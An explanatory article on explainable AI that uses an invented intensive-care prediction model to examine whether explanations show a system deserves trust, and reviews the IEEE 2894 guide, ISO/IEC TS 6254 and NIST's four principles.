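# Explainable AI frameworks, and what explanations can show about whether a system deserves trust

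## What an explanation is, and what it would have to show

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that produces accounts of why an AI system behaves as it does. Demand for such accounts grew with machine learning. In the 1970s MYCIN, an experimental program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. A machine-learning model has no hand-written rules to list. Training adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs fit example data. A large model may have billions of these parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why it turned down a loan application or flagged a scan. Some developers therefore use only models simple enough for a person to follow. Others train whatever model predicts best, then run a separate method on it to produce an account of its behaviour.

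People usually promote XAI as a way to build trust. The engineering association IEEE presents it in its 2894 guide as a route to trustworthy AI, and *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) finds that the research literature commonly assumes people trust what they understand. The paper says this assumption may be incomplete, since people may also have to trust a system because it is so hard to explain. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says more bluntly that users can trust a system without understanding its inner workings, and that existing methods serve neither end users nor developers, deployers and auditors well. Part of this disagreement is about words, because "trust" can mean a feeling or a justified judgment, and "explanation" can mean a description of what a model computed or just a story that fits its output.

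### An invented example: predicting intensive care

Suppose a hospital is considering a model that predicts whether a patient with pneumonia will need intensive care. This example and its numbers are invented. The model uses the patient's age, blood oxygen and referring hospital. Age and blood oxygen bear on how ill the patient is, while the referring hospital predicts well because of how one of them, Hospital B, refers patients. Hospital B has no ward for moderately ill pneumonia patients who need close watching, so it treats the mild cases itself and sends on only the worst.

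A model can score well by learning that habit. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts well in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. If Hospital B starts sending milder cases, a model that has learned the habit will overstate the risk for those patients, and they may take beds that others need. The hospital code is only a possible shortcut, though, because the model may give it almost no weight and referral habits may stay the same for years.

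### Explainability, interpretable models and post hoc explanations

TS 6254, a joint specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (2025), defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a given human audience understand the reasons for its behaviour. Explainability therefore depends on the audience, since an engineer may understand the intensive-care model from a chart that means nothing to the patient's family. An explanation is any output offered as an account of why the system behaved as it did. It can be a score for each input, a heatmap laid over an image, a rule, a similar past case or a paragraph of text.

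That definition is broad, as the standards bodies' own terms show. In an earlier draft of the specification, ISO/IEC (2025) distinguish a rationale from a justification, and count both as explanations. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system's decision. A justification gives information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose the model scores a 79-year-old patient with very low oxygen as high risk, mainly because Hospital B sent her. "She is old and short of oxygen" would be a good justification for the score but a false rationale.

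An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three senses of this, and later papers still use his terms. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model and step through every calculation from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, one can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, will settle on a unique solution.

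A model can have one of these properties and still mislead. Lipton's example is a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. The weight is easy to read, but a careless reader who sees a positive one will conclude that vaccines cause flu. No family of models has these properties automatically. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a branching series of yes-or-no questions, stops being simulatable once it is deep enough, and Lipton thought a compact neural network could be more transparent than such a tree. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its standard decision trees for this reason, but still calls interpretability an ill-defined concept.

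An interpretable version of the intensive-care model might consist of one rule: predict intensive care if oxygen is below 88%, or if Hospital B referred the patient and the patient is over 60. A clinician who reads the rule can see that it uses the referring hospital and question why.

A post hoc explanation, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied after training. Suppose the model is a neural network and gives a 74-year-old man from Hospital B a 70% risk. One common method is feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to the output. Here it might start from an average risk of 20% and add 15 percentage points for oxygen, 10 for age and 25 for the hospital. This is a local explanation, because it accounts for a single output. A global explanation describes how the model makes predictions in general, for instance by ranking the inputs by their influence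 across all patients. If few patients come from Hospital B, the hospital may rank last globally and still add the most to this man's predicted risk.

According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), post hoc methods address how a model behaved and do not try to reveal how it functions. Many rely on a local approximation, a simpler stand-in that is accurate only over one "slice" of the model. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it describes what the model computes. Fidelity is always in question for a post hoc explanation, but not when people read an interpretable model itself.

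### Trust, trustworthiness, reliance and fitness for purpose

Trust is a person's confidence in a system, and a system is trustworthy if it merits that confidence. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) ties both to a "contract", meaning some behaviour that the user expects, whether stated or unstated. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user trusts the system if she believes it will keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't.

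Neither of these implies the other. Jacovi and Miller imagine a user who trusts a model because its interface looks polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models, so the user may be right, but the trust is unwarranted because it would not change if someone ruined the model's predictions. They derive a test from this, which is to measure people's trust, make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

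Like a polished interface, an explanation can raise people's trust in a system without improving the system. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied a tool for Bayesian optimisation, a technique for choosing which settings to try next when each trial takes a lot of time or money. Trust scores rose significantly when the researchers added an explanation, whether as rules, as a picture or in words, and people also rated the tool as more reliable and competent. Inexperienced users may be the most susceptible. In a loan-approval task, *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found average trust of 2.98 without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. Novices responded most to the presence of an explanation, while experts adjusted their trust to the system they were using.

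The effect is far from universal. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that plan from explicit beliefs and goals, found that people trusted a trustworthy system less when given full explanations than when given none. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation reduced people's stated trust in the most accurate classifier and made no difference for a very bad one, which they distrusted regardless. That last result is only partly reassuring, because people can easily see that a classifier is nearly always wrong, but not that it relies on a shortcut that fails on one hospital's patients. A fall in trust can also be desirable if the system is poor.

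Reliance means acting on a system's output. A nurse may distrust the intensive-care model and still rely on it because the hospital's protocol requires it. Reliance is appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. To do that, they have to tell the two apart, and being more confident in every output doesn't help. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) shows that longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Anyone acting on that confidence would accept more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

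An explanation can also show when a model deserves trust. Jacovi and Miller give the example of a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. An explanation shows that it does much better on some groups of applicants than on others. The model's accuracy hasn't changed, but a loan officer now knows when to rely on it.

Fitness for purpose is narrower than trustworthiness in general. A system is fit for purpose if it performs well enough, for a stated use in a stated setting, with acceptable risk. Lipton describes a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted the probability of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, and fewer died. The model was correct about asthma patients as long as existing care continued. But if doctors had used it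 for triage, to decide who gets the aggressive treatment, it would have steered asthma patients away from the care that had lowered their risk. A good test score would have raised trust in the model without making it any more fit for triage. So those who hold that tested reliability is enough for trust have to mean reliability in the intended use.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

Evidence for a claim is an observation that is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For an observation E and the claim that a model is fit for purpose, it is

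P(E given fit) / P(E given unfit).

The odds of a claim after an observation are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 therefore means the observation has no bearing on the claim.

In an invented case, a reviewer has 100 models to assess, 50 fit and 50 unfit, so the prior probability that a model is fit is 50%. She runs an explanation method on each and asks whether the result looks plausible. It does for 90% of the fit models, which makes 45, and for 80% of the unfit ones, which makes 40. Of the 85 models with plausible explanations, 45 are fit, or about 53%, so she has learned next to nothing from an explanation's plausibility. Her likelihood ratio is 1.125 (90% divided by 80%), which falls in the band for a "minimal increase" in likelihood on the rough scale for medical tests in *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*.

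| Observation (invented figures) | If fit | If unfit | Likelihood ratio | Fitness, from a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 53% |
| Implausible explanation | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Plausible explanation, from a method that most unfit models fail | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |

In the middle row, with the same method and models, an implausible explanation shifts the reviewer's belief by about 17 points and a plausible one by 3. On these figures, an implausible explanation gives more reason to doubt a model than a plausible one gives to trust it.

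An unfit model often yields a plausible explanation, partly because its fault may affect only some cases. If the intensive-care model misuses the hospital code, it may do so for a minority of patients and rely on oxygen and age for the rest, so that most of its local explanations look as they should. People may also fail to notice that an explanation is inadequate. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites work by Langer and colleagues, who found that people notice when an explanation is missing but may be content with an empty one. The sense of having understood is also a poor guide. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a language model would answer follow-up questions. When they had the model's explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

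The likelihood test has a longer history in safety engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, apply it to assurance cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated setting. They insist that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation. One of their examples concerns a test oracle, which engineers use to judge whether a test has come out right. The engineers have validated the oracle thoroughly against the previous version of the system, but if the requirements have since changed, that validation shows nothing about how the oracle handles the new ones. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby put the value of this evidence at zero.

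Bloomfield and Rushby offer two ways of expressing the weight of evidence. The first, from I. J. Good, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The second, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum, which gives a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for worthless evidence. The reviewer's plausible explanation scores 0.1/1.7, or about 0.06. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against calculating such figures in most cases. They think rough judgements of low, medium and high are enough, because most of the benefit comes from asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false.

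The reviewer also cannot simply collect more explanations. At a ratio of 1.125, she would need 19 plausible ones to raise her confidence that a single model is fit from 50% to 90%, and they would have to be independent of one another given whether the model is fit. Nineteen outputs of one method applied to one model are not independent in this way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to the most advanced AI systems, argues that, in general, a second piece of evidence adds more weight the more surprising or diverse it is relative to the first.

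### Four questions inside one claim

ISO/IEC TS 6254 calls evaluating trustworthiness the overarching goal of explainability, but says that different groups use it differently. Developers want to find bugs, users want to decide how much to rely on a system, and service providers want to show that they comply with the law. The claim that explanation leads to trustworthy AI covers all of these uses at once, so it is easier to examine as four questions.

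An explanation has to describe how the model reaches its decisions. The attribution for the 74-year-old gave the hospital 25 points, which is accurate only if the network uses the hospital code in that way. A doctor may find the numbers sensible even if it doesn't. Agreement with the model's outputs isn't enough either, because an explanation that mentions only age and oxygen might match the model's decision for nearly every patient if the hospital changes the decision in just a few cases.

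*Does it expose faults?* Even with a perfectly accurate explanation, people still have to find the fault. Somebody has to look at patients from Hospital B, notice the 25 points, and know enough about local referrals to see that something is wrong.

*Does it improve people's decisions?* A clinician ought to discount the inflated scores and keep using the sound ones. Researchers cannot tell from ratings of trust whether she does; they have to compare decisions made with and without the explanation. People also find it hard to know when they are wrong. When participants in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) checked facts with an AI system's help, their confidence in their mistaken judgements still averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. An inaccurate explanation could also improve a decision by luck, if it led the clinician to recheck a misread oxygen level.

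*Does it support a claim of fitness?* The hospital's managers have to decide whether to use the model on their own patients. If a faithful global explanation showed that the referring hospital has no influence on any prediction, it would remove one serious reason for doubt. But the managers would still not know how often the model misses a patient who needs a bed.

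## How the IEEE 2894 guide structures explanations

IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IEEE Std 2894-2024) is a 55-page document on how to build explanations into AI systems and how to judge them. The board of the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), which develops IEEE's standards, approved the guide on 15 February 2024 (IEEE SA, 2024), and IEEE released it on 30 August (IEEE, 2024).

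### The project's history and status

The project that produced the guide, P2894, began in 2020. IEEE SA (2020) listed it among new projects on 3 June 2020, under the committee for learning technology. IEEE SA's page for the guide gives the authorisation date as 29 June 2023, which would have left less than eight months to write it. But IEEE SA (2023) listed P2894 among modified projects on that date, under the Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee, so 2023 is when IEEE approved a change to the project. Under the rules in IEEE SA's *PAR Submitter Overview and Process* (2024), a working group has four years to finish and must file a modified request to change the scope, purpose or other elements of its draft.

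The Chinese digital bank WeBank led the work on the guide. *Project to set standard on Explainable AI approved* (Cheng, 2020) reported that 21 institutions, including Tencent and Huawei, joined the first meeting in July 2020. The participants elected Fan Lixin, a WeBank scientist, as chair.

The project's stated aim changed before publication. The 2022 scope described a framework to make XAI easier to adopt. Its purpose was to help make machine learning explainable to end-users, decision makers, regulators and developers, and the text did not mention trustworthiness. By 1 August 2023, about a month after the modified authorisation, IEEE's *Draft Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had a new scope that began with the aim of increasing the trustworthiness of AI systems. The published guide keeps that wording. The timing suggests that the new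 aim came in with the modified request, although moving the project to another committee might have required a request anyway.

IEEE 2894 is a guide, despite the "Std" in its number. IEEE uses "standards" as a general name for several kinds of document, which IEEE SA distinguishes by how binding they are. A standard in the narrow sense contains mandatory requirements, usually written with "shall". A recommended practice sets out the procedures that IEEE prefers, usually written with "should". A guide suggests alternative approaches to good practice and makes no "clear-cut recommendations". A company can therefore follow IEEE 2894, but the guide gives an auditor no list of requirements to check the company against.

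In a separate project, IEEE is developing a standard, P2976, that will define the mandatory and optional requirements a system must satisfy to be recognised as explainable. It will have separate definitions for partially explainable systems and for fully or strongly explainable ones. IEEE SA dates the project's authorisation to November 2025.

### What to explain, how, and to whom

IEEE sells the guide as a PDF for about €78, and its public pages cover little beyond the scope, purpose and abstract. Elia, Lopez and colleagues (2025) describe the contents more fully in *MQG4AI*, citing the guide page by page. They designed a template for planning and documenting high-risk AI projects, then compared its section on explanation with the guide to check whether they had covered everything. Their account is secondary, they were looking for agreement, and some of their paraphrases are loose.

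Elia and colleagues describe the guide as dividing explainability into three aspects (page 14). Content type is what to explain, communication is how to explain it, and stakeholders are the people who receive the explanation. The same model can therefore need several explanations.

Elia and colleagues turn these aspects into a form for developers to fill in. The developer records the purpose of an explanation, such as validating the model, checking how someone prepared the data or informing the people affected. She then makes four further entries:

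- whether the method works with any model or only with one type;
- whether it covers a single prediction or the whole model;
- what form the output takes;
- whether the explanation comes from a finished model or requires changes to the model itself.

Elia and colleagues match purpose to the guide's "content", and the other four entries in their form to "communication". The fit is not very good. Purpose is why somebody wants an explanation, not what it explains. A developer might use three attribution scores to debug the model, while a doctor uses the same scores to decide about a hospital bed. Whether a method works with any model is also an awkward match for "communication", because it matters a great deal to the developer but doesn't affect how the doctor reads the chart. The form also has no entry for the stakeholder, which the guide treats as a separate aspect. Elia and colleagues instead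 infer the stakeholder from the purpose and give details elsewhere in their template.

### Stages and methods

The guide divides the work into three stages (page 20). In pre-modelling, before training, developers examine the data, since its quality affects the quality of the explanations. During modelling, the developer can build explainability into the model, for example by choosing a decision tree. In post-modelling, after training, the developer produces explanations of the model, and customers and "subjects" evaluate the choice of explanation. Subjects are the organisations or entities that an AI product or service affects (page 21).

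*Applications of Explainable AI for 6G* (Wang, Qureshi and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar division and gives an example for each stage: feature engineering (choosing and transforming the inputs) during data collection, a decision tree during training, and LIME once the model is in use. LIME is a post hoc method that fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one prediction.

Elia and colleagues depart from the guide's stages in their own template by grouping interpretable models and post hoc methods in a single explanation stage. They separate this stage from model development so that teams can work on both in parallel. The separation makes planning easier but suits interpretable models poorly, because the choice of model largely determines the explanation. They concede that development and explanation are more closely linked for these models.

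The guide also sorts XAI methods into types and describes the situations that suit each type. Elia and colleagues mention two types. Model-specific methods exploit the architecture of one kind of model. In a neural network, for instance, gradient-based methods measure how much a tiny change in each input changes the output. Data-centric methods focus on improving the training data so that the model performs better. Calling this explanation stretches the usual meaning of the word, because better data doesn't explain why a system did something. But data-centric methods can change the model, while an attribution chart has no effect on it unless somebody acts on the chart.

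### The intensive-care model for a developer, a doctor and a patient

IEEE lists health care among the guide's example uses, so the guide's scheme should work for the invented intensive-care model. Suppose the developer has records of 1,000 past patients and chooses a neural network. The 74-year-old man from Hospital B arrives, and the network puts his risk at 70%. The customers are the hospital that buys the model and the hospital's doctors, and the patient is the subject.

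| Recipient | What to explain | How to explain it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Patterns in the data; which inputs matter overall; scores for many individual patients | Tables and charts, with results for fidelity and sensitivity | All three |
| Doctor | Why this patient's risk is 70% | A bar chart giving oxygen 15 points, age 10 and referring hospital 25, with a note on the model's limits | Post-modelling |
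| Patient | The main reasons for his own score, and who decides about his care | A few plain sentences, and someone to ask | Post-modelling |

The developer makes her first table before there is a model to explain. Of the 1,000 patients, 200 needed intensive care. Hospital B referred 60 of the 1,000, and 42 of those 60 (70%) needed it, compared with 158 of the other 940 (about 17%). With a gap that large, she ought to ask what is different about Hospital B before she trains a model.

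But she may not know whom to ask. In Elia and colleagues' account, developers act before training, and customers and subjects join in afterward. The doctor who could quickly explain Hospital B's referral habits would then not see the problem until the model was finished. A developer could still invite him earlier, and Elia and colleagues count a lack of domain experts as a risk.

The doctor's chart needs a note because the scores alone do not show how much data supports them. Elia and colleagues give the example of a pop-up that warns a physician of possible inaccuracies when the patient is a woman and the training data came mainly from men. The equivalent here would be a note that only 60 of the 1,000 training patients came from Hospital B, and that the model may overstate the risk if the hospital has changed whom it refers.

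The patient's version is the hardest to get right. He might read that the program estimated a high chance of his needing intensive care, mainly because of the hospital that referred him, his oxygen level and his age, and that a doctor will make the decision. The hospital contributed most to his score, so leaving it out would make the text a justification and a false rationale. A designer might well want to leave it out anyway, because it sounds odd and could upset him. Choosing an explanation to suit its audience, which is central to the guide's scheme, can therefore conflict with fidelity.

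### How the guide judges an explanation

Elia and colleagues list four kinds of evaluation in the guide: qualitative, quantitative, subjective and objective (page 23). They describe these inconsistently. In their summary of the guide, they tie qualitative and quantitative evaluation to usability and the user's experience, and subjective and objective evaluation to the quality of the explanation, which can be expressed mathematically. But when they compare the guide with their own template, they tie subjective evaluation to usability and objective evaluation to quality.

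The second version makes more sense, because a doctor's opinion of a chart is subjective and it would be strange to class it as a mathematical property of the explanation. The discrepancy may result from word order. In the later passage, Elia and colleagues list the four kinds as "qualitative, subjective, quantitative and objective". If "the first two" and "the second two" referred to that order, the two descriptions would agree. Only the guide's own text could confirm which description is correct.

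Even the second version treats two distinctions as one. An evaluation is subjective if it rests on somebody's opinion, and quantitative if its result is a number. If doctors rate the chart's clarity from 1 to 5, the result is both. If a reviewer notices that an explanation cites the patient's blood pressure, which the model never receives, the finding is objective and qualitative. Elia and colleagues' template also puts conciseness and coverage under usability, although a computer could measure both without asking users.

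Subjective evaluation in the guide covers whether the results satisfy the user's requirements and whether the user thinks the system complies with regulations. The user's view of compliance depends on what he knows about his rights (page 25), so it is a weak check. A patient who does not know that he is entitled to an explanation is unlikely to complain about a poor one.

Elia and colleagues single out fidelity and sensitivity among the objective criteria. They confirm that fidelity is in the guide but don't report how the guide proposes to measure it. Researchers have several tests for fidelity, such as scrambling the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes. Sensitivity is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly (page 12). Suppose a nurse measures the 74-year-old's oxygen again and gets a reading one percentage point higher. The model's estimate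 falls only from 70% to 69%, but oxygen's share rises from 15 points to 26 and the hospital's falls from 25 to 13. A doctor would wonder about the referral after seeing the first chart, but would concentrate on the man's lungs after seeing the second.

An explanation can have low sensitivity and still be useless, as it would be if it gave every patient the same three scores. Sometimes the model's prediction also changes abruptly, and an accurate explanation has to change with it. The simple rule that could replace the network predicts intensive care whenever oxygen is below 88%, so for a 50-year-old from another hospital the prediction flips between 87% and 88%. An evaluator therefore needs to know an explanation's fidelity before she can tell whether its sensitivity is a fault.

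The guide defines sensitivity in terms of a small change around one test case. Elia and colleagues present their robustness measure as a way to calculate it, but their measure compares explanations from models trained and tested on slightly different portions of the data. An explanation might barely change when the nurse repeats the oxygen reading but change a lot when the model is retrained on another sample of patients, so a good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other.

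### Criteria for transparent models

The guide also has three criteria for the model's transparency (pages 23 and 24), with the same names as Lipton's: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. Decomposability means roughly what it does for Lipton, since it concerns whether people can understand the model's individual components. The other two have different meanings from his, at least as Elia and colleagues describe them.

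Lipton's test of simulatability was whether a person can step through the model's whole calculation. Elia and colleagues describe the guide's simulatability as examining how the model's behaviour changes with varying data, which an engineer could do even with a network that nobody can follow. *ConSim* (2025) uses the word in a third sense, for how accurately someone can predict the model's outputs. In its experiments, the predictor first gets a description of the task and a global explanation, then sees some cases with the model's predictions, and finally guesses the model's predictions on new cases. The simulatability score is the share of correct guesses. The predictor in such experiments is usually a person, though *ConSim* used a language model.

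A system can satisfy one of these meanings and fail another. If the intensive-care network followed the oxygen level in 95 cases out of 100, a doctor who had noticed this could predict its outputs very well. The network would score highly in *ConSim*'s sense and still fail Lipton's test. It might also rely on the hospital code in the other five cases, when the doctor most needs to understand it.

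The meaning of "algorithmic transparency" has shifted similarly. Lipton applied the term to the training procedure, while Elia and colleagues describe it as clarity about how particular combinations of inputs produce particular outputs. It is unclear whether IEEE redefined the terms or Elia and colleagues paraphrased them loosely. Either way, a hospital whose supplier calls a model "simulatable" should ask what test the supplier ran.

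Elia and colleagues also treat these criteria as not directly related to explainability. Under the definition in ISO/IEC TS 6254, they clearly are related, because someone who can step through a model can understand the reasons for its outputs.

### Trustworthiness and what the criteria measure

IEEE aims to make AI systems more trustworthy, but most of the criteria that Elia and colleagues report assess the explanation: whether users find it satisfactory, whether it matches the model and how easily it changes. The transparency criteria do assess the model, but a completely transparent model can still be wrong. For example, the rule that flags anyone over 60 from Hospital B is easy to follow but still relies on the shortcut.

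IEEE's published scope is broader and includes "measurable solutions to evaluate AI systems" and their performance, including accuracy, safety, security, privacy and resiliency. Other descriptions suggest that the measures evaluate the explanations. An abstract for IEEE's *Guide for an Architectural Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* applies them to "XAI systems", and IEEE SA's summary refers to "performance evaluation of XAI". The 2022 scope specified evaluation "in real application systems", but the published scope omits that phrase. The guide may contain performance measures that Elia and colleagues had no reason to discuss. But listing accuracy or safety is only useful if somebody tests the system in its intended setting and decides what result is good enough.

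Elia and colleagues propose a score for explanations from LIME and SHAP, another popular attribution method. The evaluator gives an explanation 0 or 1 for fidelity and a value between 0 and 1 for robustness, then multiplies the two. As a rule of thumb, Elia and colleagues consider a score above 0.8 good. They make clear that the score shows only whether LIME or SHAP explanations are appropriate for the model.

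Suppose a developer builds two versions of the intensive-care model, one that relies on the hospital code and one that ignores it. The explanations for both pass the fidelity check and have a robustness of 0.9, so both score 0.9. Doctors find the explanations equally clear. But only the version that relies on the code will go wrong if Hospital B changes which patients it refers. The score was equally likely for the fit and unfit models, so it is not evidence of fitness.

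Subjective criteria can be misleading. Elia and colleagues include how far an explanation fosters trust under usability. An explanation that makes doctors more confident in the version with the shortcut does better on this criterion, but it also makes them more likely to act on inflated scores.

The best argument for the guide is that its fidelity and sensitivity criteria give the developer reason to believe the explanations. One explanation gives the hospital 25 points and the other gives it none, and that difference is evidence about the models if she can believe both. The criteria work like the calibration of a thermometer. A nurse needs calibration to trust the reading, even though calibration doesn't show whether a patient has a fever. On this view, it is no objection that the criteria don't measure the system's performance, since other tests do that.

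The guide is also right to start with the data. The table of outcomes by referring hospital would take the developer very little effort, and it could reveal the problem before she had trained a model. It is also useful that the guide separates objective from subjective evaluation, because a false explanation that everybody likes would still fail on fidelity. IEEE 2894 is a guide, so it offers developers a choice of methods and does not certify that systems using them are trustworthy.

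Under this defence, getting from an explanation to a more trustworthy system takes more steps than IEEE's one-sentence aim implies. The developer has to see the 25 points, ask a doctor about Hospital B, remove the hospital code, retrain the model and test it on new patients. If the model then performs well for Hospital B's patients even after referral habits change, it has become more trustworthy, and the explanation helped. The model's trustworthiness doesn't change if she files the chart with the project's documents and does nothing else.

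## Other frameworks, and how explanation software is built

Other frameworks divide the audience for explanations differently from IEEE 2894, and they vary in whether they require an explanation to be true. They don't include the software that delivers a chart to someone who can act on it, so developers have to build it.

### ISO/IEC TS 6254

ISO/IEC published TS 6254 in September 2025, and INCITS (2026), a US standards body for information technology, adopted it unchanged the next year. About two-thirds of its roughly 65 pages classify explanation methods, describe them or illustrate their properties. The specification gives guidance on choosing among these methods, so a system cannot pass or fail it.

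ISO/IEC list ten kinds of stakeholder, including users, developers, subjects, companies that supply data or platforms, integrators who assemble a system from parts, evaluators, auditors and regulators. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) proposes four groups, which a hospital would probably find easier to work with. They are developers, operators, validators and subjects, sorted by what people know and want. A doctor is an operator, who knows a lot about medicine and little about models, while a developer is the reverse.

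Dhar and colleagues then recommend LIME and SHAP for developers and validators, and counterfactuals for operators and subjects. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Under their scheme, the bar chart for the 74-year-old is a poor choice, and the doctor would do better with a sentence such as "with the same age and oxygen but another referring hospital, his risk would have been 48%".

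ISO/IEC divide a system's life into eight stages, from inception to retirement. Four come after deployment: monitoring, continuous validation, re-evaluation and retirement. These later stages matter for the intensive-care model because its shortcut could start to do harm if Hospital B changes its referral habits. A developer who studies explanations only before release could find the hospital's 25 points, ask about them and be told, correctly, that the pattern holds, but someone has to ask again a year later in case it has changed.

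The ISO/IEC specification also has separate clauses, under verification and validation, on evaluating the explainability component and on what explainability contributes to evaluating the system, two tasks that are easy to confuse. It makes the same division for development and deployment. A developer who checks whether the 25 points match the network's behaviour is evaluating the component. An evaluator who sees the 25 points and calls Hospital B is using the component to evaluate the model. She needs the developer's check because a false chart would either prompt a needless call or give her no reason to make one, but she can't infer from a passed check what she will hear on the call.

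ISO/IEC's range of methods is wider than most people would expect. They sort technical approaches into four groups:

- empirical analysis, such as studying errors or removing parts of a model to see what changes;
- post hoc interpretation;
- inherently interpretable components;
- designs that build explanation into the system's architecture or task, for instance by having it generate a rationale as an extra output.

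The first group includes "fine-grained evaluation", which usually means breaking a test score down by type of case. Suppose testers find that the intensive-care model raises false alarms for 5% of patients overall and 30% of those from Hospital B. Most engineers would call that a test result, but it counts as an explainability method here. It might also expose the shortcut sooner than any attribution chart. Whether trust needs explanation, or testing is enough, therefore depends partly on whether such a breakdown is classed as explanation or testing.

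Some of the definitions are looser than an evaluator would want. The March 2025 ISO/IEC draft defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes that an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. This covers only agreement with outputs, so an explanation can be accurate in this sense while leaving out the hospital code. One of the draft's stated objectives is to ensure "that a decision was taken for the right reasons". Only a rationale can help with that, but the draft also accepts justifications as explanations, so a hospital should ask its supplier which kind it has received.

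The draft has a more demanding definition of trustworthiness, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". A model that works perfectly but that nobody can check would not qualify. This helps make sense of ISO/IEC's claim that the overarching goal of explainability is to evaluate trustworthiness, because an explanation may be one way to check a model. But some claims can be checked without an explanation. For example, a hospital can verify a claim about missed patients by counting them.

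TS 6254 ends with an annex on concerns and limitations. Its headings in the draft include confirmation bias, over-interpretation, information overload, risks to security and privacy, and "excessive persuasion", with a separate entry on how persuasive explanations affect people with different levels of expertise. BSI, the UK's national standards body, launched the document with a press release, *Global guidance set to drive trust and transparency in AI decision-making* (2025), which describes explainability as having "an essential role to play in building public trust" but does not mention the warning about persuasion.

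### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a shorter route. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed four properties for systems that have to be explainable, while accepting that some systems may not need explanations:

- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
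- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients understand what it supplies.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only in conditions for which its developers designed it, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle is met by any reason, right or wrong. For the 79-year-old whom Hospital B referred, "She is old and short of oxygen" would be enough. Her family would understand that explanation, so it would also satisfy the second principle. It fails on accuracy, because the model scored her as high risk mainly for another reason. Phillips and colleagues are stricter here than the ISO/IEC draft, under which the same sentence could count as a justification.

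They don't insist on completeness, though. Their example is a weather alert that reads "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" It leaves out why forecasters expect a tornado, but people need to understand it quickly and get to shelter. Likewise, a short explanation for a patient can be acceptable as long as it keeps the main reason for his score.

Phillips and colleagues also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. The network can be right about a patient while the chart misrepresents how the network reached its decision, or the reverse, so evaluators need to measure both.

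Of the four principles, knowledge limits bears most directly on fitness for purpose because it restricts what the system does. A developer could satisfy the other three without changing any predictions. Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. If the program is given a picture of an apple, it should report that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurred, it should report that instead of guessing the species.

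Suppose the intensive-care model is wrong about 12 patients in 100. Its developer changes it to give no answer when its confidence is low. It then gives no answer for 15 of the 100 patients, including 8 it would have got wrong. It now makes 4 errors in 85 answers, or about 5%, and doctors assess the other 15 patients without it. The hospital can decide whether 5% is acceptable and whether its doctors have time for the extra work.

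This safeguard can miss errors caused by a shortcut. Once Hospital B starts sending milder cases, the model treats a 70-year-old with a mild infection like any other patient from there. It may be very confident in its prediction, because his age is within the normal range and the hospital code is familiar and was a strong predictor in training. All 4 remaining errors could involve patients like him.

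It is also unclear how to test whether a system meets the knowledge limits principle. Phillips and colleagues review ways to measure whether explanations are meaningful and accurate, but they leave out knowledge limits because they knew of little work on evaluating them. NIST's explainability page still lists the 2021 text as the final version.

Phillips and colleagues also applied their principles to people, and found that people's explanations of their own judgements are largely unreliable. As people gain expertise, their reasoning becomes more automatic and harder to put into words, and having to explain a decision can make the decision worse. Juries often misunderstand forensic scientists. So a hospital that demands an accurate explanation of every risk score may be holding the model to a higher standard than its consultants meet. Phillips and colleagues leave open whether machines should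 meet a higher standard than people.

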